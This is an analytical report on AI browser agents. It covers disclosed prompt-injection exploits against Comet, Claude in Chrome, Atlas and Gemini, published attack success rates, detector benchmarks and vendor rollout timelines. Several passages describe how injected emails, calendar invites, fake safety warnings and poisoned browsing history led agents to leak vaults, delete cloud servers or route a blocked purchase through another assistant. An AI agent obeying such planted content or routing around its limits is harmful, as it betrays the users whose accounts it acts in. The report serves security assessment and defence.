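| 2 October 2025: free for everyone on desktop | Brave's first flaw, reported again as not fully fixed; LayerX's reports, marked "not applicable"; Brave's screenshot flaw, one day old |
| 20 November 2025: Android | Zenity's two attacks, neither fixed until 2026; SquareX's findings, public for one day, with the function already disabled |

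There is no sign that the disclosures delayed any release. Perplexity made Comet free six weeks after Brave published an account takeover exploit and warned that the fix did not fully work. It released the Android version two weeks before it first contacted Zenity. Zenity demonstrated its attacks on computers, so the Android version may not have had the same flaws, but the desktop browser stayed available to everyone while Perplexity worked on the fixes.

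The only recorded delay, from May to July 2025, came after the April audit. Perplexity may have spent that time fixing the flaws Trail of Bits found, though PPC Land does not give a reason. The iPhone version also seems to have been late, for reasons not given.

Some disclosures led Perplexity to limit what the assistant could do. Perplexity disabled a function in response to SquareX's publication and removed the assistant's access to local files in response to Zenity's report. It did not reduce the number of people who had the product.

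### The controls users have

Perplexity introduced its main set of user controls in November 2025. According to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025), the update let the assistant work across several tabs at once and required the user's explicit approval before it clicked links, filled in forms or extracted data. This implies that it had previously done at least some of these things without asking. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* adds that Perplexity measured an improvement of about 23% on long tasks in its own tests.

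A panel beside the page shows each step and the assistant's reasoning. The same update made the assistant pause at logins and purchases and let users choose between one-time and standing permission. Accounts differ on whether the assistant always asks permission. AlternativeTo describes approval as required, while The Hans India wrote that the assistant "may ask" whether to act.

In the same month, Perplexity added a panel called Privacy Snapshot to Comet's start page, according to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls* (2025). The panel lets users block the assistant on particular sites or turn off all its actions on the web. TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot* reports that Perplexity automatically deletes queries after 30 days if it identifies them as sensitive.

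Zenity dates the site blocks to February 2026, so Perplexity may have extended the November version then. Perplexity added the stricter confirmations and the block on local files at about the same time. Engadget's article from November 2026 also describes a switch that controls Comet's access to browsing history.

These controls let a careful user restrict the assistant tightly. A user who keeps the default settings gets the confirmations and the block on local files, but the assistant can still open any site where the user is signed in, including a password manager's.

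### Perplexity's case

Perplexity argues that the agent belongs to the user. In November 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity keep Comet's assistant off its shopping site. *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes Perplexity's blog post in reply, which said that a user agent has "exactly the same permissions you have" and acts only at the user's request and on the user's behalf. On this view, a company that blocks the agent is blocking a customer. Perplexity compared Amazon's position to denying people the right to hire an assistant.

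This is a reasonable argument about websites, since a shop that accepts a customer's human assistant needs a good reason to refuse a software one. It is less convincing as a guide to security, because a human assistant would not normally give an employer's passwords to a stranger on the instructions of a calendar invitation. In the attacks on Comet, the assistant used the user's permissions to follow someone else's instructions. Perplexity published its post on 4 November, one day after Zenity had reported that an invitation could make Comet give away a password vault.

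Trail of Bits recommended nearly the opposite, that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires. The two principles are compatible if the user decides which permissions to give the agent for each task, much as people do with human assistants. Comet's allow-once option and site blocks partly make this possible.

Perplexity also defends how it finds and fixes flaws. Its spokesperson told Help Net Security that it had a "thriving bug bounty program", which pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and that researchers were working on vulnerabilities around the clock. This makes sense for a new kind of product, because the company's own staff can't anticipate every attack, and both Brave and Zenity found flaws that remained after a professional audit. Perplexity said in November 2025 that it knew of no attacks aimed at Comet users, and the researchers were also reporting demonstrations,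 not real victims.

Perplexity's record of quick patches is mixed. It had a first fix for the flaw Brave reported within two days, and it disabled the function SquareX described within about a day of publication. But it took 114 days from Zenity's first report to a fix that Zenity could confirm, longer than the ten weeks Google needed for the flaw in its Gemini panel. Some of those 114 days passed before Perplexity had spoken to the researchers. Finding flaws after release also leaves users exposed in the meantime, and from October 2025 anyone could use Comet.

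The number of exploits disclosed in Comet should not count too heavily against it. Comet was available early, and Guardio chose to test it for that reason. Brave also found an injection flaw in Fellou, another AI browser, and Trail of Bits wrote that any agent with access to signed-in accounts faces similar attacks.

Perplexity also built BrowseSafe, a system that scans content for injections before the agent can act on them, and published a paper on the subject. According to The Decoder, the company considers attacks that blend into realistic website content the most dangerous. Zenity's invitation fits that description, since it hid the attack beneath plausible meeting details.

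### The class action over browsing data

In November 2026, Perplexity users filed a class action against the company in a federal court in California. They allege that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page a user visits, even if the user has switched off access to browsing history and never opened the assistant. These addresses can contain search terms, passwords or account numbers, and together they may reveal a user's health, politics or religion.

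The complaint calls the switch "worse than offering no privacy at all" because it led people to believe their browsing was private. The plaintiffs want Perplexity to change the feature. Perplexity had not replied to Engadget's request for comment by publication.

These are allegations, and Perplexity may have an explanation it has not yet given. The central claim is easier to check than most claims about AI agents, since a technician can record what the browser sends when the switch is off. If true, it contradicts the "privacy by default" approach that, according to Digital Watch's *Comet browser update puts privacy in users’ hands*, Perplexity advertised for the new panel in 2025.

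Perplexity had a commercial reason to want such data. PPC Land reported that Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, spoke in May 2025 of tracking users' activity through the browser to build advertising profiles. His remarks don't show that the company collected the data after users had refused. Still, the case concerns a permission that the other controls don't cover. Blocking the assistant on a site limits what the assistant can do there, but may not limit what the browser sends to Perplexity.

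## What the published injection figures and outside tests show

When a company opens its browser agent to more people or lets it do more without asking the user, it assumes that only a few injections will succeed. Attack success rates are the most direct evidence for that assumption. Anthropic published these rates when it started its pilot in August 2025, moved to a beta in November 2025 and declared general availability in August 2026, using a different test each time.

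### Anthropic's three tests

| Published | Attacks | Model | Without the safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025 | Four browser-specific types | Not named | 35.7% | 0% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 tries per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% with August's safeguards, 1.4% with November's |
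| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% with November's safeguards |
| August 2026 | The same stronger attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% with all safeguards |

The first row comes from the pilot announcement. In the text, Anthropic described 23.6% as the rate without its safety mitigations, but the chart caption refers to a product with "only previous safety mitigations", so it is a little unclear which mitigations, if any, were in place.

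The 11.2% figure doesn't match a single run of each of the 123 cases, since 13 successes would be 10.6% and 14 would be 11.4%. The 23.6% figure does, with 29 successes. Anthropic may have run each case several times. Four runs per case would fit both figures, with 116 and then 55 successes in 492 attempts. It may also have dropped some cases or averaged across scenarios. Nothing here suggests that the 11.2% figure is wrong, but readers can't tell how many attempts it is based on.

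The second row covers attacks that only an agent would be likely to notice, such as instructions in invisible form fields, in the text of a web address or in a tab's title. Anthropic did not give the size of this set, but the smallest that could produce 35.7% is 14 attempts with 5 successful attacks. If the set was that small, the later 0% would mean little, because an agent that fell for 19% of such attacks would still resist all 14 about one time in 20.

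Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" on the day Anthropic published it. Anthropic, too, wanted it lower before a wider release.

In November, Anthropic replaced the fixed list of cases with an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment (a simulated browsing task), and Anthropic measured the share that succeeded. Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the 1.4% rate for Opus 4.5 represents about 30 to 45 successful attacks.

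The 1.4% rate per attempt doesn't show how the successes were spread across environments. They could all have come from two or three environments, or the attacker could have broken into nearly every environment once. Anthropic did not say how many environments the attacker broke into at least once. Someone who can send a victim 100 different emails needs only one to work, so that number would be a better measure of the risk from a persistent attacker than the 1.4% rate.

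Anthropic's November chart also includes a retest of the safeguards it launched the pilot with in August. Those safeguards had halved the attack success rate on the August test, but against the new attacker they cut it only from 13.8% to 10.7% for Sonnet 4 and from 8.0% to 7.6% for Opus 4.5. The improved safeguards brought the rate down to between 1.4% and 2.4% for all four models in the chart.

For general availability, Anthropic reran an evaluation from around the time of the pilot on its newest models. No attack succeeded, even with the probes and classifiers off. Anthropic sensibly retired the test, since it could no longer show which model was better. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. With probes and the action classifier both on, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful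 attacks by hand and said all were in low-severity scenarios.

### One model at 1.4% and at 16.7%

The rates in the table's last column appear to fall from 11.2% to 1.4% to almost nothing, except for Opus 4.5. With November's safeguards, it let through 1.4% of attacks in the November test and 16.7% in the August 2026 test. The rate rose because Anthropic used harder attacks, not because the model had got worse.

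The tests also differed in whether the model reasoned at length before acting. Anthropic turned this extended thinking off for the November test but ran the 2026 tests with it on, because it can't be turned off for Fable 5. The model that had judged which attacks succeeded in November was no longer available, so Anthropic moved to a more capable grading system with manual review. Anthropic says that system produces fewer false positives, which would lower the newer figures. The grading therefore can't explain the rise, and the harder attacks are the most likely cause.

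The safeguards fared worse than the model against stronger attacks. In November 2025 they cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, stopping more than four fifths of those that would otherwise have worked. Against the stronger attacks they cut it only from 17.6% to 16.7%, stopping about one in twenty. August's safeguards had also looked strong in their original test but did little against November's attacker.

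Anthropic had opened the extension to every paid plan by the end of 2025, when the November result was its latest published evidence and it had not yet built the later test. The November figure was a fair reason to think the extension had improved since August, but a poor estimate of what a skilled attacker could do to it. Criminals in December 2025 could use techniques outside Anthropic's test, and later evidence suggests that about one in six good attacks that reached the model would have worked if no user had been checking.

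Comparisons within one test are much more reliable. On the 2026 attacks, without safeguards, the rate fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. Both models faced the same kind of attack under the same grading, so Opus 5 does resist more, although Anthropic ran the two with different thinking settings.

Anthropic's percentages count only the attacks that reached the model, and an agent may never open the page or scroll to the comment that contains the instruction. If testers planted 1,000 injections and the agent came across 500 and obeyed 88, the published rate would be 17.6%, although only 8.8% of the planted attacks succeeded. Anthropic says fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than the other models, so its chart makes Opus 4.5, the older model, look worse than a count of all planted attacks would. Leaving out unseen attacks is still reasonable, because an agent may miss an injection through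 luck or by being bad at its task, and neither is a defence.

Anthropic gives a fourth figure on its Help Center safety page. In a passage about Opus 4.8, as of 21 November 2026, it tells users that its current configuration reduces attack success to "less than 0.08%". It describes a test that combines known effective techniques, which is almost the wording it used for its November 2025 attacker. The figure therefore probably comes from the older kind of test, and a user who reads it as the risk from a capable attacker today would be too optimistic. Anthropic also says on the page that the risk is not zero and that new attacks may fall outside the evaluations.

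Old figures can also overstate the risk. Borah (2026) still treated 11.2% as the current rate in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, published nine days after general availability. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents.

The 2026 results are relevant to automatic approval because Anthropic measured the 0% and 0.3% rates with the classifier that does the approving. They are less informative about users who skip all approvals, because those users give up the classifier. For Opus 5, their risk presumably lies between the 3.8% measured for the bare model and the 0% measured with the full set of safeguards. The announcement also doesn't state the sample size behind the 0%. If no attack succeeded in 300 attempts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. With 3,000 attempts, the ceiling would be about 0.1%.

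### What a small rate means after many attacks

A success rate of 0.3% sounds negligible until the attacks add up. If each attack succeeds independently with probability 0.3%, the chance that one attack fails is 0.997, and the chance that 100 all fail is 0.997 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 74%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.997^100 ≈ 26%.

If each attack has a 0.3% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 231 attacks. Over 100 attacks, the chance is about 76% at the November 2025 rate of 1.4%, and nearly 8% at a rate of 0.08%.

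These rates are per attack, not per page visited, and nobody has published how many attacks an ordinary user's agent encounters in a year, which may be very few. For a company with millions of users, the total number of successful attacks matters more than any one person's odds. At a 0.3% success rate, a million attacks would produce about 3,000 successes on average, whether or not the attacks are independent.

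The 26% figure assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for two reasons. First, attacks are often copies of one another, which lowers the risk. If three designs in every thousand always work and the others never do, sending one randomly chosen design 100 times has a 0.3% chance of success, because every repeat has the same result as the first attempt. Second, attackers learn, which raises the risk. An attacker who finds a working design will use it again and succeed close to 100% of the time until the company notices.

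*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, shows both effects. The researchers took prompt injections found on real websites and tried them, unchanged, against seven models acting as agents on 1,024 tasks. The injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of the tasks. When an automated attacker revised each failed injection, using feedback on why it had failed, for up to 64 attempts in all, success rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

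The table sets three of those results beside what the independence formula would predict if all 64 attempts were as good as the first.

| Model | Original injection | Predicted after 64 attempts | Observed after up to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |

Sonnet 5 did much better than the formula predicts, probably because when one version of the attack failed on a task, the revisions tended to fail too. GPT-5.5 did much worse than predicted because the attacker improved. Its starting rate was the lowest of the seven, so it would have looked like the safest model if testing had stopped there.

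The automated attacker had some advantages over a criminal, since it could reset the scene after each failure and study the agent's behaviour. But anyone with a subscription can practise on their own copy of a browser agent and attack strangers only once something works, so the revised figures may be more realistic for a determined attacker. They are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0% to 0.3%, because Chen and colleagues tested the models without the companies' probes, critics and confirmations.

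Success rates also varied widely with the attacker's goal. Some goals required only a changed answer, such as a biased summary, while others required the agent to change something, for example by sending a message. Against Sonnet 5, the revised attacks achieved 40.57% of the first kind of goal and 7.90% of the second. The rates were 81.43% and 28.52% for GPT-5.5, and 96.86% and 83.51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second kind is closer to what a company risks when it lets an agent act without asking first.

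### What OpenAI, Google and Perplexity have published

OpenAI's longest public account of its browser defences, a December 2025 post on Atlas, describes how the company's automated attacker works. The attacker proposes an injection, sends it to a simulator, receives a full trace of how the target agent would react, and revises the attack several times before committing to it. Unlike outsiders, it also has access to the target's private reasoning. It found attacks that unfold over tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not come up with. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

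The post gives no attack success rate from before or after that training. It shows that OpenAI looks hard for attacks and fixes what it finds, but not how often attacks still work. OpenAI might answer that a single percentage would mislead, and Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.5 would support that. But Anthropic's figures, despite their faults, allowed outsiders to see that the November safeguards had fared badly on harder attacks.

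There appears to be no public attack success rate for Google's Chrome agent either, although Google measures one internally. The closest outside figures are Chen and colleagues' results for Gemini models. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite's attack success rate started at 4.00%, the highest of the seven models, and reached 93.55% after revision.

These are poor results for Google's models, but they are weak evidence about Chrome because the experiment left out Google's critic, origin limits and confirmations. If anything, the figures support Google's assumption that a page can fool the model. Only a test of the whole product could show whether the surrounding checks make up for that, and Google has the means to run one and publish the result.

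Perplexity has published more research than Google or OpenAI on spotting injections, and it has released its data for others to use. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) built 14,719 web pages with the clutter of real sites, planted instructions in some of them, and measured how well different models told the malicious pages from the harmless ones. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were justified. Perplexity's own detector scored 90.4%, against 86.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.5% for GPT-5 at their best settings.

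F1 measures how accurately a detector flags injected instructions, not how often attacks succeed. Flagging an instruction doesn't necessarily stop the agent from following it, and the agent may ignore an instruction that the detector misses. In the paper's tests of more than 20 models, average accuracy was above 90% for instructions hidden in a page's code but around 75% for instructions written into a visible paragraph. Among the eleven attack types, accuracy was lowest, at 76.0%, for attacks in languages other than English. Detectors may therefore catch the invisible white text in the companies' own examples more easily than a plausible sentence in a product review.

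In a later outside test, the security firm Lasso got 36% of its attacks past Perplexity's detector within hours using standard techniques, according to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*. That figure covers only the detector. Comet's model may still refuse an attack that gets through, and its confirmations may stop it, so 36% is not the chance of hijacking Comet.

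Zhang and colleagues reasonably complained that many benchmarks remain private, especially those that the large model providers cite before a launch, which leaves outsiders unable to track progress. Perplexity does publish its detection data, but neither of its papers measures how often an injection succeeds against Comet itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no documented safety evaluation results or third-party testing for Comet. Trail of Bits' audit, which became public the same month, partly fills the gap in third-party testing, but it describes successful attacks without giving a success rate.

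### Detecting an attack and resisting it

*BrowseSafe++*, the successor to that first benchmark, uses injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. An injection classifier or a list of telltale phrases picked out about 1.09 million suspicious pages, not counting duplicates. Three models then cast six votes on each page, and Chen and colleagues kept the 58,036 pages with at least four votes for a real attempt to redirect an agent.

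People plant injections on ordinary websites, so the evidence is not limited to demonstrations by security firms. It is unknown how common such pages are, because the researchers started from pages that already looked suspicious. The paper doesn't report that any of these injections harmed a user.

The researchers then found that models often follow injections they can recognise. In about 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection during a task, the same model labelled the page an attack when asked about it separately. Recognising an injection when asked is easier than noticing it during another task. This is a good reason to put a separate checker beside the agent, as Anthropic and Google do, instead of relying on one model to do the task and spot attacks.

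Separate checkers make mistakes too. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models in this test, caught roughly 96% of the attacks but also flagged about one harmless page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged fewer than 5% of the harmless pages but missed between a fifth and a quarter of the attacks. Perplexity's new small detector did better on both measures, with an F1 of 98.29 on pages in their original code, at about $0.18 per thousand pages. But it had trained on pages from the same collection, and Lasso's result shows how its predecessor did against people trying to evade it.

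Two of the paper's results rank Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in opposite order, a puzzle similar to the one with Opus 4.5. When another model judged whether an agent had followed an injection, it found that Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had both recognised and obeyed the attack on 19.74% of pages, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 1.97%. The experiment with revised attacks checked whether the attacker had achieved his goal, and there GPT-5.5 failed more than twice as often as Sonnet 5.

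Other outside figures are higher than the companies' own. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites a test in a mixed web and desktop environment where attack success rates reached 42.9% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60% against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's November 2025 chart gives 13.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet without safeguards. The paper also cites an attack generator, trained by reinforcement learning, that succeeded 72% of the time against GPT-5 and 26% against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's figures could still be accurate, since these tests used different settings from the extension's, but it would be unwise to treat any company's figure as an upper limit.

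### One page shown to four browser agents

Side-by-side tests of finished products are rare. *Voluntary Servitude*, a November 2026 paper, includes a small one of Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Codex browser, Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Brave's assistant. The researchers put up a single review page that promoted a particular listing and asked each agent for a recommendation 20 times per type of attack. One type was an ordinary injected instruction, and the other imitated a safety warning, on the theory that a model trained to be careful will defer to one.

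Edge chose the attacker's listing in every trial with the false warning, Comet in 60% and the Codex browser in 20%. The ordinary instruction worked on Edge in 20% of trials and never on Comet or Codex. On Brave's assistant, the two attacks succeeded equally often.

The ordinary injection never succeeded against Comet or Codex, so Perplexity and OpenAI could both have claimed a perfect score by reporting only that test. Their defences seem to work against this familiar kind of attack, but the false warning got past them because it did not look like one. It succeeded in 12 of 20 trials against Comet and 4 of 20 against Codex. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but its size is much less certain, because Comet's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81% and Codex's from 6% to 44%.

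The comparison also rests on one page, and the attacker got only a bad recommendation, which is the less dangerous type of goal. It didn't include Claude in Chrome or Google's auto browse. It is still the closest thing to a like-for-like test of two of the four companies' products.

### The Black Hat demonstration

On 5 August 2026, three weeks before Claude in Chrome became generally available, Zenity Labs presented attacks on five browser agents at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. The targets were Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. Zenity called the attacks PleaseFix. In each case, the agent read hostile content during a normal task and acted on it using the user's accounts.

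Zenity reports successful attacks on Claude, Atlas, Gemini and Comet. When the victim asked Claude to summarise an inbox containing a malicious email, the attack stole Gmail messages, shared the victim's Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. Atlas sent phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp. After Zenity planted false entries in the browser history, which Gemini treated as facts about the user, the agent deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account. Such entries stay until someone clears the history by hand. Zenity also used Comet and Gemini to take control of the victim's computer through software running on it.

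Some of these attacks got past fixed limits, which the earlier sections treated as the most reliable kind. Zenity bypassed the blocks Google and Microsoft had set to stop their agents from opening pages served by the user's own computer. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* called OpenAI's browser "the most hardened agentic browser we have tested", but OpenAI's limit applied to Atlas's clicks. When Atlas would not complete an Amazon purchase, the attack had it ask Amazon's shopping assistant, which placed the order on the victim's card without a click.

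The companies responded differently. Zenity had reported the Claude attacks in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classified them as "informative", a label that usually means a report needs no immediate fix. OpenAI acknowledged the Atlas report in January. Both sets of attacks were still unpatched when the research came out, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. Perplexity had already blocked its assistant from local files. Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported that some of the five companies had issued fixes while others argued that the behaviour was intended, but it did not say how Google replied.

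The answer "intended" is less evasive than it sounds, because an agent that reads email and acts in other accounts is doing what its users want. Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, agreed that "this is not a bug we can patch away" but drew the opposite conclusion. If a company can't patch the behaviour, it can only restrict what the agent may do or accept the risk. Atlas closed four days after the presentation, as OpenAI had already planned, but its successors also act in signed-in accounts.

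Zenity's demonstration proves that severe attacks were possible but, unlike the companies' statistics, doesn't show how often they would work, or how many attempts Zenity needed. Zenity sells protection for AI agents and had announced a $125 million funding round that week. It reported no victims. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, refers to significant harm to users, but software wrote that summary.

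The timing is still awkward for Anthropic. Zenity's first report came within weeks of the 1.4% figure, and the 16.7% in Anthropic's later test suggests that the extension was as open to skilled attackers that winter as Zenity claimed. In its general-availability announcement, Anthropic doesn't mention the demonstration or say whether the new classifier would stop it. The classifier might well stop it, since sharing a whole Drive is very different from summarising an inbox.

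Zenity says its attack worked even in the mode where Claude asked before acting. If so, manual approval was a weaker safeguard than it looked, and Anthropic may have lost less protection than critics feared when it made automatic approval the default. Anthropic would need to run the same attacks in both modes, with real people approving the actions, to show that. Its published browser figures include no such comparison.

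## Which company moved faster

Perplexity took the least time to open its agent to everyone, and OpenAI was the first to include one in a paid plan. Google had outside testers before either of them but was the last of the four to let all subscribers on a plan use an agent in their own browsers. Anthropic started last but reached every paying customer in fewer days than OpenAI did.

The table lists when each company first reached each of seven milestones. A date counts even if the permission covered only one country or a few testers, or if the company later withdrew it.

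| Point first reached | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any outside user | 23 January 2025 (Operator) | 26 August 2025 | 11 December 2024 (Mariner) | June 2025 |
| All subscribers on one paid plan | 23 January 2025 (Pro, US) | 24 November 2025 (Max) | 9 June 2025 (AI Ultra, US) | 9 July 2025 (Max) |
| Every paying user | 8 August 2025, except Go | 18 December 2025 | Not reached | 2 October 2025 |
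| Free users | Atlas browser without the agent, 21 October 2025 | Not reached | Not reached | 2 October 2025 |
| The user's own logged-in session | 21 October 2025 (Atlas) | 26 August 2025 | 11 December 2024 for testers, 28 January 2026 for subscribers | June 2025 for testers, 9 July 2025 for subscribers |
| Placing an order with the user's approval | Probably 23 January 2025 | 26 August 2025, prohibited by August 2026 | 11 December 2024, later left to the user | Before 21 October 2025 |
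| Acting without approval of each step | 23 January 2025 | 26 August 2025, as an option | 11 December 2024 | July 2025 |

Perplexity's June date comes from The Keyword's *Perplexity launches Comet AI browser globally*, which reports that a small group of Windows users tested Comet before the July launch. In October, Perplexity opened the browser to Free, Pro and Max users at the same time, according to iPhone in Canada's *Perplexity Opens Comet Browser to Everyone Worldwide* (2025). Pro subscribers therefore got access no earlier than free users, unless they had already come off the waitlist. The free version had usage limits, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity makes its Comet browser free, taking aim at Chrome*.

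Google began rolling out auto browse on 28 January 2026. On 26 August 2026, it said it was still releasing the feature gradually and that some people might not have it yet.

### Purchases and approvals

The dates for purchases are the least certain. Operator asked before any significant action, which presumably included placing an order. OpenAI was explicit that Atlas could make purchases, giving the example of an agent that buys the ingredients for a dinner party and has them delivered. Google and Anthropic allowed purchases early and later became stricter. Mariner could buy something once a tester confirmed it, but auto browse fills in the order form and stops before the final checkout, according to Jacobs in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"*.

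The companies barely differ in the last row, because all four agents could click and type without asking each time from their first release, though Claude's users had to choose that mode. A more useful comparison is when users could leave an agent working while they did something else. Google allowed ten simultaneous tasks from June 2025, and OpenAI allowed scheduled tasks from July. Anthropic let Claude continue in a background tab from 16 September, and Perplexity was offering its Background Assistant by 2 October. Perplexity led on audience but may have been last here, although the first and last dates are less than four months apart.

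In January 2026 Jacobs wrote that auto browse users "do not need to monitor the process", since Chrome alerts them when it finishes a task or needs permission. That makes it easy to ignore Google's advice to keep watching.

Anthropic's automatic approval arrived in August 2026 with the rebuilt side panel, which TechRadar's *Claude Cowork is coming to your Chrome browser* reported on the 13th. Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI, whose Operator had never stopped before every click, as Claude does in manual mode. Anthropic went further than Google on consequential steps, because software now checks Claude's form submissions and messages, whereas Google aims to ask the user about both.

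Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to allow its agent on financial sites. From October 2025, OpenAI's Atlas could act on a bank's site as long as the user was watching. On 2 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still listed banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the sites that Claude might block by default. By November, Claude could open such sites if the user agreed. Anthropic was therefore more than ten months behind OpenAI, unless it changed the rule earlier without updating the page, as it did with the beta label.

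### How the starting point changes the ranking

The next table shows the number of days between some of these dates. Perplexity's figures are ranges when they depend on the date of its first tests, because only the month is known.

| Interval in days | Perplexity | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outside user to all subscribers on one plan | 9–38 | 90 | 0 | 180 |
| First outside user to every paying user | 94–123 | 114 | 197 | Not reached |
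| First outside user to all subscribers on one plan, in their own browsers | 9–38 | 90 | 271 | 413 |
| Mariner's first testers to all subscribers on one plan, in their own browsers | 210 | 348 | 314 | 413 |

OpenAI was the fastest to reach one paid plan, because it skipped the stage of hand-picked testers and sold Operator to Pro subscribers on the first day. It was the third-fastest to reach every paying user. Anthropic and Perplexity are too close to separate on that second measure, unless the count starts at Comet's public launch on 9 July 2025. Comet became free for everyone 85 days after that launch, though Perplexity counted 84 in its announcement.

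Google's 413 days can't be compared directly with Comet's 85 because the two numbers measure different things. Google's count starts when it let testers try Mariner, a slow and unreliable prototype extension whose design later influenced auto browse. If Google had kept Mariner inside the company until AI Ultra subscribers got it in June 2025, the count to the auto browse launch would have been 233 days. That is shorter than the 271 days OpenAI took to get from Operator to Atlas, but subscribers would not have received anything sooner. Auto browse itself went to US subscribers on two plans on the day it launched, so counting from that launch gives no delay.

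But Google was slow to reach other countries. Auto browse came to Android phones 202 days after its US launch and reached India within 260 days. Google came closest to serving every paying user when it expanded Gemini Spark on 30 July 2026, 596 days after Mariner's first testers got access, but the expansion left out much of Europe.

Comparing intervals also favours companies that start late. Anthropic began its pilot 215 days after OpenAI released Operator, so it could learn from what had happened to other companies' agents. It then took less time than OpenAI to expand to every paying customer, but still got there 132 days later.

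Measuring every company from the same day avoids these distortions and answers the customer's question of who offered the product first. For an agent that works in a subscriber's own signed-in browser, Perplexity was first, followed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Perplexity was 203 days ahead of Google. OpenAI was just 34 days ahead of Anthropic, and at that point Atlas ran only on Macs.

### How many people the agents reached

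A product open to everyone can still have far fewer users than a rival's paid plan. The published numbers count different things, so they allow only rough comparisons.

The best series of user counts is for Claude's extension. Its Chrome Web Store listing, Anthropic's *Claude*, showed 500,000 users on 12 January 2026, less than four weeks after Anthropic had opened the extension to every paid plan. The listing showed 9 million on 14 June and 12 million on 31 July. *Claude Chrome extension security report*, from the extension-scanning service Extension Auditor, put the number at 21 million by 5 November, a 42-fold increase in under ten months. More than half of those users had installed the extension while Anthropic still called it a beta, before declaring it generally available in August.

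The store counts installations, and some may belong to people who cannot use the agent, because anyone can add the extension to Chrome but Claude works in it only for paying customers. The count also doesn't distinguish people who let Claude act on pages from those who installed the extension once and forgot it.

OpenAI released its Chrome extension on 7 May 2026, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Now Works in Chrome With New Extension* (2026). By 14 November, OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, the extension's store page, showed 9 million users, so the extension took at most 191 days to reach that number. Claude's extension reached it at most 178 days after Anthropic opened it to all paying customers. The two grew at about the same rate, even though OpenAI's extension also works in Edge, Brave and Opera and Anthropic's runs only in Chrome. MacRumors also reports more than 4 million weekly Codex users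 in May, but that figure covers the whole programming tool and doesn't show how many of them let it use their browser.

Comet has far fewer users than its early availability would suggest. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, wanted "tens to hundreds of millions" of users in 2026 after a desktop release to a "few hundred thousand" testers, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity’s Comet aims to dethrone Chrome on phones*. In August 2026, AppGoblin's *Comet* estimated that the Android app had 3.1 million installations and 217,000 monthly users, so about 7% of installations were in use in a given month.

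AppGoblin's estimate leaves out computers and iPhones. But even if Comet had ten times as many active users there as on Android, the total would be about 2.4 million, far below the bottom of Srinivas's range. Sacra's *Perplexity*, a company profile, gives more than 100 million monthly users, but that figure covers all of Perplexity's search and agent tools, and most of those people may never have opened Comet.

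Google had the largest potential audience by far. EMARKETER put Chrome at 3 billion users in October 2025, when Comet's waitlist was in the millions. The Claude extension's 21 million installations equal 0.7% of Chrome's users, and the ChatGPT extension's 9 million equal 0.3%. If Google gave auto browse to one Chrome user in a hundred, 30 million people would have it, more than had installed either extension.

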